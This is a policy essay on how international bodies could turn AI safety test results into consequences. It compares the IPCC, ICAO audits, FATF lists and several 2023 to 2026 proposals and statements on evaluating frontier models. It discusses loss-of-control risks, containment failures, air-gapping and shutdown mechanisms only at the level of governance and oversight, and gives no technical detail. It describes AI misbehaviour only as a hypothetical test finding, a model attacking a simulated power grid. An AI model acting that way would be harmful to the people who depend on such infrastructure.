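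Encryption does not change who may test a model. When Anthropic judged its first Mythos model too dangerous to release, the British institute was the only non-American body with access to assess its safety, according to CEPA, a think tank. Another country's institute would have needed the same permission even if it had offered to use an enclave. Access can also end during a test, because whoever launches the enclave can switch it off, and their government may be able to order them to.

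## Who decides what follows from a test result

Suppose a joint team tests an unreleased model and finds that it shuts down a simulated power grid in 12 of 20 attempts. Both governments accept the figure. The developer still wants to release the model, its home state sees no reason to interfere, and other states are alarmed. The joint body could only report the finding. It could also publish a verdict on how well the home state supervises its developers, or put that state on a list that reduces its trade. Listing a state takes much more authority away from governments than a report, which takes very little. Older institutions already do all of these things without an international court or an agreed theory of sovereignty.

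### A report that governments approve line by line

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988, does no research of its own and sets no limits on emissions. Scientists assess published research in reports that often exceed a thousand pages. Government delegates then meet the lead authors, usually for about a week, and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the chapters, but they can't keep a sentence in the summary if a government insists on removing it. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without editing them.

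Politics therefore mostly affects what the summary leaves out. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained after a session in Berlin in April 2014 that delegates had deleted almost three-quarters of his part of the summary. The full report kept charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, but delegates removed them from the summary, partly because some governments feared that others would use the categories in the next climate negotiations.

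Once a government has approved a sentence in an international report, it can hardly dismiss that sentence as foreign propaganda, and its own citizens can use it. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The judges relied heavily on a range of cuts in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The Netherlands had never given the panel any power over its emissions, and the obligation came from a Dutch court applying human rights law that the Netherlands had accepted.

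Governments have backed away from findings that their own delegates approved. In October 2018, delegates to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) approved a summary on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait stopped a UN conference from formally "welcoming" the report. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC, which shows that even a body that only reports can lose an important member.

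If governments approved AI findings this way, the home state in the example would probably accept "12 of 20 attempts", since its own experts had checked the number. It might push to include the words "under laboratory conditions" and oppose a sentence saying that no existing safeguard prevents such attacks. The argument could easily take a week, and each full round of the climate panel's reports takes five years or more. This procedure would suit slow questions, such as whether a kind of test predicts real harm, much better than a decision about a model due for release next month.

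### An audit of the regulator

Since 1999 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has audited how its member states oversee aviation safety. Its auditors don't inspect airlines. They check eight parts of a state's system:

- aviation law
- detailed regulations
- a working authority
- qualified staff
- technical guidance
- licensing
- continuing surveillance
- a way to resolve safety problems

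ICAO publishes a score for each state. If a state's failures create an immediate risk, for example because it licensed airlines without checking them properly, ICAO can also declare a "significant safety concern".

Thailand shows how serious the consequences of a poor audit can be. ICAO audited the country in January 2015 and found serious problems in how it licensed airlines. Within months, Japan and South Korea had stopped approving new flights by Thai carriers. ICAO announced a significant safety concern that June, and in December the American aviation authority downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which barred Thai airlines from opening new routes to the United States. Thailand created a new aviation authority and began relicensing its international airlines from scratch. ICAO removed its warning in October 2017.

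Other states decided for themselves whether to turn Thai aircraft away, without any order from ICAO. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, aviation's founding treaty, states must recognise each other's certificates only if the issuing state meets the minimum standards. A bad audit gives every other state a reason to withhold that recognition, and each can refuse the aircraft because it controls its own airports.

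Politics mainly affects what happens after audit results are published, when each partner chooses its own response. European regulators did not ban Thai airlines in 2015, but the United States kept its downgrade of Thailand until 2025, more than seven years after ICAO had withdrawn its warning. Disputes over status also leave gaps in the audits, since ICAO does not audit Taiwan as a member state.

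An AI body could do the same kind of audit without access to any model. Its auditors would ask whether the law requires tests before release, whether the testers have enough staff, whether anyone can stop a release, and who reads incident reports at night. In the summer of 2026, they would have found that Australia had no duty to report an AI intrusion and that staff checked the security inbox once a day. In the United States, they would have found a capable testing centre that relied on voluntary agreements with developers. A rival could not have learned from either finding what a particular model could do, so the difference in gains would have been small.

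A good regulator can still approve a dangerous product. The United States scored far above the world average in the International Civil Aviation Organization's audits of national aviation oversight, yet its regulator certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months, killing 346 people. Most other countries had relied on the American certificate. China ordered its airlines to ground the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and the United States followed two days later. If AI regulators were audited in a similar way, other states would know that the home state had a testing system, but not whether it had judged a particular model correctly.

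### Lists that make banks act

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 governments founded it in 1989, and it still has no treaty. Experts from other countries examine a state's laws and how well they work. Three times a year, the members decide by consensus which countries to put on each of two lists. The "grey list" names countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses by a deadline. For countries on the "black list", such as North Korea and Iran, FATF asks all governments to take protective measures.

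When a country is grey-listed, banks run more checks on customers there, delay transfers or close accounts, even though the listing does not require anyone to stop doing business with the country. They do this because they could face penalties at home if they handled criminal money. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6% of a country's GDP on average. The effect is difficult to isolate because listed countries often have other economic problems, but governments treat the lists as costly. Pakistan, which is not a member of FATF, worked through 34 required actions between 2018 and 2022 to get off the grey list.

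Politics affects which countries are on the lists. In 2021 India's foreign minister reportedly told members of his party that Pakistan was on the grey list because of India's efforts. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, but Ukraine's repeated requests to blacklist Russia failed for lack of consensus. The United States has never been on either list. Its 2016 evaluation gave it the lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but its other ratings were good enough to avoid a listing. Banks would also be unlikely to treat the United States as they treated Pakistan, since most of them need access to dollars.

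### The AI bodies that report

The expert group that writes the International AI Safety Report is one of two bodies that do for AI roughly what the climate panel does for climate change. Governments commissioned the report at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the group of about a hundred experts, who summarise the published evidence on what AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. Some 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers for the first full edition, in January 2025. *Time* reported that the United States declined to back the second edition in February 2026.

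Governments can comment on drafts, but Bengio and his writers decide what goes in the report. This lets them publish every year and include findings that some governments dislike. However, no government has agreed to any particular sentence, so ministers can ignore the report more easily than a summary that their own delegates spent a week editing.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2; the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel covers only non-military AI, and its annual report may inform policy but not prescribe it. Even so, an American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. In September the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the panel's first short brief and invited experts from AI laboratories and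 safety institutes to contribute.

Neither body tests models, so they could mention the attack on the simulated power grid only if the evaluators published the results or shared them with the two bodies. A home state that controls access to the model may well prevent both.

### Proposals to make results count

In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed a consortium of AI developers and outside evaluators. They thought developers, evaluators and regulators dealt with one another in too many separate conversations. The consortium would give them a common channel, divide up the testing and turn the results into standards. It could also help developers coordinate their response to an alarming evaluation. For instance, if one company's model failed the power-grid test, its competitors might agree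 to check their own models before anyone released another.

The consortium was needed, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues could list only six outside evaluators of large-scale risks that September, though they did not claim the list was complete. Because its members would be companies and evaluators rather than governments, the consortium could avoid many arguments about sovereignty, but each member would still be subject to its home state's power. For example, the American order to Anthropic in June 2026 would have cut foreign evaluators off from the company's models whatever the consortium had agreed.

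*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and his co-authors, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, not companies or models. Each government would license and supervise the developers on its own territory, and the organisation would check whether that supervision met a common standard, in a process similar to an aviation audit.

The penalty for an uncertified jurisdiction would be closer to a FATF listing, but stricter. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used its AI, and could also refuse to sell it AI chips. A carmaker in another state that designed its brakes with a model from an uncertified jurisdiction would lose its customers in every certified state, so it would have a strong reason to switch models. The certifying organisation would never have to enter a laboratory. Certifying jurisdictions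 rather than states might also make it easier to include Taiwan.

Trager's plan depends on which countries join first. If the certified group included the United States and most other large markets, an uncertified country would lose a great deal. If the United States stayed out, the members would have to give up American models and many products made with them, and would probably suffer more than the country they meant to pressure. If the United States joined and China did not, China would see certification as another American export control.

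A group of scientists made a milder suggestion the next year. They proposed an international body that would make sure states adopt basic precautions, including model registration and "tripwires", or levels of capability that trigger a response (Fortune, 2024). Like ICAO's auditors, the body would examine what governments had put in place. The scientists left for later the hard question of how far it could go to ensure that governments complied.

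### The model of bank regulation

In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a July paper for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, Stauffacher (2026) tries to keep the binding part of any agreement small. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on extra rules that apply only to banks whose failure could damage the world economy. Regulators score large banks on size, complexity, links to other banks and similar measures. Banks with higher scores must hold more capital, and their national supervisors enforce the requirement. The extra rules cover both American and Chinese banks.

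Stauffacher would divide AI rules into three layers. The first, a treaty, would cover only the loss of human control over the most advanced systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. In the second, states would cooperate voluntarily on test methods and incident reports. In the third, each state would decide everything else for itself, such as data policy and how people may use AI within its borders.

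The treaty would apply only to systems trained with at least about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations and with abilities well beyond those of earlier systems. This compute threshold is 10 to 100 times the European Union's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The UN scientific panel would review the figure regularly, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Stauffacher thinks rivals could accept such a rule because it would apply to American, Chinese and European models alike.

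A neutral rule can still have unequal effects. If one country's company crosses the threshold a year before its rivals, that country bears the duties alone for a year. Bank supervisors also have the legal power to inspect a bank's accounts routinely, and AI supervisors have no comparable power. Stauffacher does not say who would test systems under the treaty or who would act when a state breaks it. The scheme would leave governments with less to argue about, but they would still have to argue about who controls a model that crosses the threshold.

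Stauffacher's other condition is that states without frontier developers get access to the technology, through open models and shared regional computing centres. He argues that they won't support a treaty on extreme risks otherwise. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries belonged to none of the major AI governance initiatives. Stauffacher wants governments to negotiate both the treaty and the access in the UN's Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes that meeting as the first that all UN members had devoted to AI governance. The nuclear treaty contains a similar bargain, and many poorer countries think the nuclear powers never fully kept their side of it.

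Under the most demanding proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), states would halt dangerous advances in capability without waiting for a test result, while people kept using today's AI. States would cap the computation used in training and track the chips. Governments would not have to argue over whether 12 of 20 attempts justifies a ban, because the model would not exist. But they would give up far more authority than under any of the other schemes, and each would need great confidence that the others were not training models in secret.

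### What leaders and scientists asked for in autumn 2026

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Japan and India had not signed the September statement of Finland's president and Norway's prime minister a day after its launch. Kazakhstan signed the statement after signing the agreement for China's AI organisation in Shanghai, so supporting one camp's project evidently does not prevent a government from joining the other's.

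In a carefully worded statement on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders said they wanted companies to adopt mandatory testing but did not specify who would make it mandatory. They wanted qualified evaluators to have "sufficient access", which a developer and an evaluator might define very differently. The new institution would "enable" verification, which could mean sending inspectors or merely publishing a method. It would convene states when a model crossed a threshold, but the leaders did not say what those states could decide or whether the developer would have to wait for them. Hindustan Times points out that the statement does not create an agency, set any thresholds or bind anyone.

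Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports his argument that the European Union and the United States could act immediately by enforcing European AI law and existing laws against hacking, with prison for company heads or fines in the billions. He is probably right about the delay. The European Commission can already demand tests and fine developers, but the hacking laws are less promising, as Australia found after the breach of its health portal.

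In October, 463 AI experts from 34 countries published an open letter about models that can carry out cyberattacks. *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* recounts that they wanted developers and testers to "air gap" such models by default, cutting them off from the internet and other outside networks. They also proposed an international body that would work out safer ways to give models some access, record every containment failure reported to it and eventually publish the reports.

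CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with two of the signatories, did not sign the letter and has attributed the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures. The signatories partly agree with him. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that they described some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Engineering failures do not weaken the case for a register. Aviation authorities collect reports of ordinary engineering mistakes because other companies are likely to repeat them.

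An air gap, however, would make joint testing harder, because foreign evaluators could no longer query the model from their own offices. They would have to travel to the developer's premises or have their questions loaded onto the isolated machine, and the home state could refuse either. An air-gap rule, though sensible for security, would therefore strengthen the home state's control. The international body would need to make an exception for evaluators. Otherwise, the states with the most dangerous models would also have the best excuse for keeping foreign evaluators out.

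### The Paris commitments

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 leaders, researchers and company heads, many of them by video. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the resulting text, which the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives in full. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI among the companies that signed. Britain's and Japan's leaders and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but their countries were not among the initial signatories. No official representative of the European Union was on the list of participants, according to the news report *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*.

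ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to develop a common evaluation framework that uses the International Network's work and covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also promised to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public repository and to improve warnings about serious incidents. Developers would let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and would build in ways to shut the models down. Governments would open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

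This is the most practical of the autumn's three initiatives. A shared repository would let a small country see results it could never produce itself, and standard formats would make differences between two institutes' scores easier to explain. But the commitment to share covers only non-sensitive results. The power-grid finding would almost certainly count as sensitive, and the published commitments do not name anyone to decide that. If the developer or its home state decides, it may withhold alarming results and leave the repository with mostly reassuring ones.

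Libnanews (2026) notes that the French announcement contained no timetable and no penalties, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text has no means of enforcement (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The missing signature of the United States matters at least as much, because OpenAI and Anthropic promised to admit independent experts, but the American government can order them not to, as it did in June. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states might supervise models in different ways, so some governments apparently want to share tests without agreeing on what follows from the results. Britain plans to take up the subject during its G20 presidency in 2027.

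| Body or proposal | Who tests | Who sees the results | Who acts | Dispute left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Nobody; experts review published tests | Everyone | Each government, if it wants to | How much risk is acceptable |
| UN scientific panel | Nobody; experts review the evidence | Everyone | Each government, if it wants to | Whether the UN should have a role at all |
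| Evaluation consortium, 2023 | Outside evaluators | Its members and regulators | Developers, together | Whether a home state may forbid a test |
| Certified jurisdictions, 2023 | National regulators | The regulators; the new organisation sees how they work | Certified states, through trade bans | Who may judge a state's supervision |
| Three-layer scheme, July 2026 | Unnamed for the binding rules | Unspecified | Unnamed | Who enforces the treaty against a home state |
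| September statement | Qualified evaluators | Unspecified, apart from shared incident reports | States meet, with unspecified powers | Who sets the thresholds and what they trigger |
| Scientists' letter, October | Developers and testers, with outside oversight | A new body, later the public | Developers isolate their models | Who can compel a report |
| Paris commitments, November | Qualified independent experts | The public, unless a result is sensitive | Developers and national governments | Who decides what is sensitive |

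### When consequences drive members away

These cases only loosely support the idea that states are more likely to leave a body that has more power over them. The United States has turned against the climate panel and the UN's AI panel, though neither can make it do anything. FATF imposes costs on countries, yet more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. One likely reason is that its founders expected other countries to bear most of those costs. The United States and China can't expect the same of a body that tests frontier models, because most of those models are American or Chinese.

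A simple calculation shows when a penalty can work. Let V be what a state gains from membership, p the chance of an adverse finding, F the cost of fixing the problem, and L the cost that other states impose if it does nothing. After an adverse finding, the state chooses whichever of F and L is smaller. Membership is therefore worth

V − p × (the smaller of F and L)

Say V = 4 and p = ½. If the remedy is a law on incident reporting, F might be 3. A penalty of L = 5 is then enough to make the state pass the law, and membership is still worth 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. If the remedy is to shelve a frontier model in the middle of a race, F might be 12, and the state would accept a penalty of 5 rather than shelve the model. A penalty above 12 would be enough to make it shelve the model, but membership would then be worth 4 − 6 = −2, so the state would leave.

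A penalty can generally change a state's behaviour without making it leave only if F is less than V/p, which is 8 here. Findings about reporting rules, security or staffing could carry real consequences below that limit, but a finding that requires the United States or China to give up its best model probably could not.

The calculation assumes that a state escapes the penalty by leaving, but leaving does not protect a state from FATF's lists. If outsiders faced a penalty of 3, even the state in the second example would stay, because −2 is better than −3. But someone has to impose that penalty. Japan could refuse new Thai flights and lose very little, whereas a country that refused American AI models might deprive its hospitals and banks of their best software. The threat would be more believable if several suppliers sold comparable models.

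Stronger consequences also make it harder to agree on the test itself. Suppose a treaty banned any model that failed even one of 300 safeguard trials. Two honest institutes could then reach opposite verdicts on the same model by chance alone. They could explain the difference in a report, but if a ban depended on the result, the developer's government would have a strong reason to accuse the institute that failed the model of bias. The nuclear test-ban organisation avoids that pressure by leaving the verdict to governments.

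A joint body could start with a consequence that is easy to accept. The home state would still decide whether to allow a release, but it would have to announce its decision and reasons within 30 days of an adverse finding. The founding agreement could also let other members restrict the model during that time without breaking any promise to the home state, much as aviation law lets them refuse a certificate. A home state that valued the release more than its reputation could still go ahead, and the other members would have to decide whether they could do without the model.
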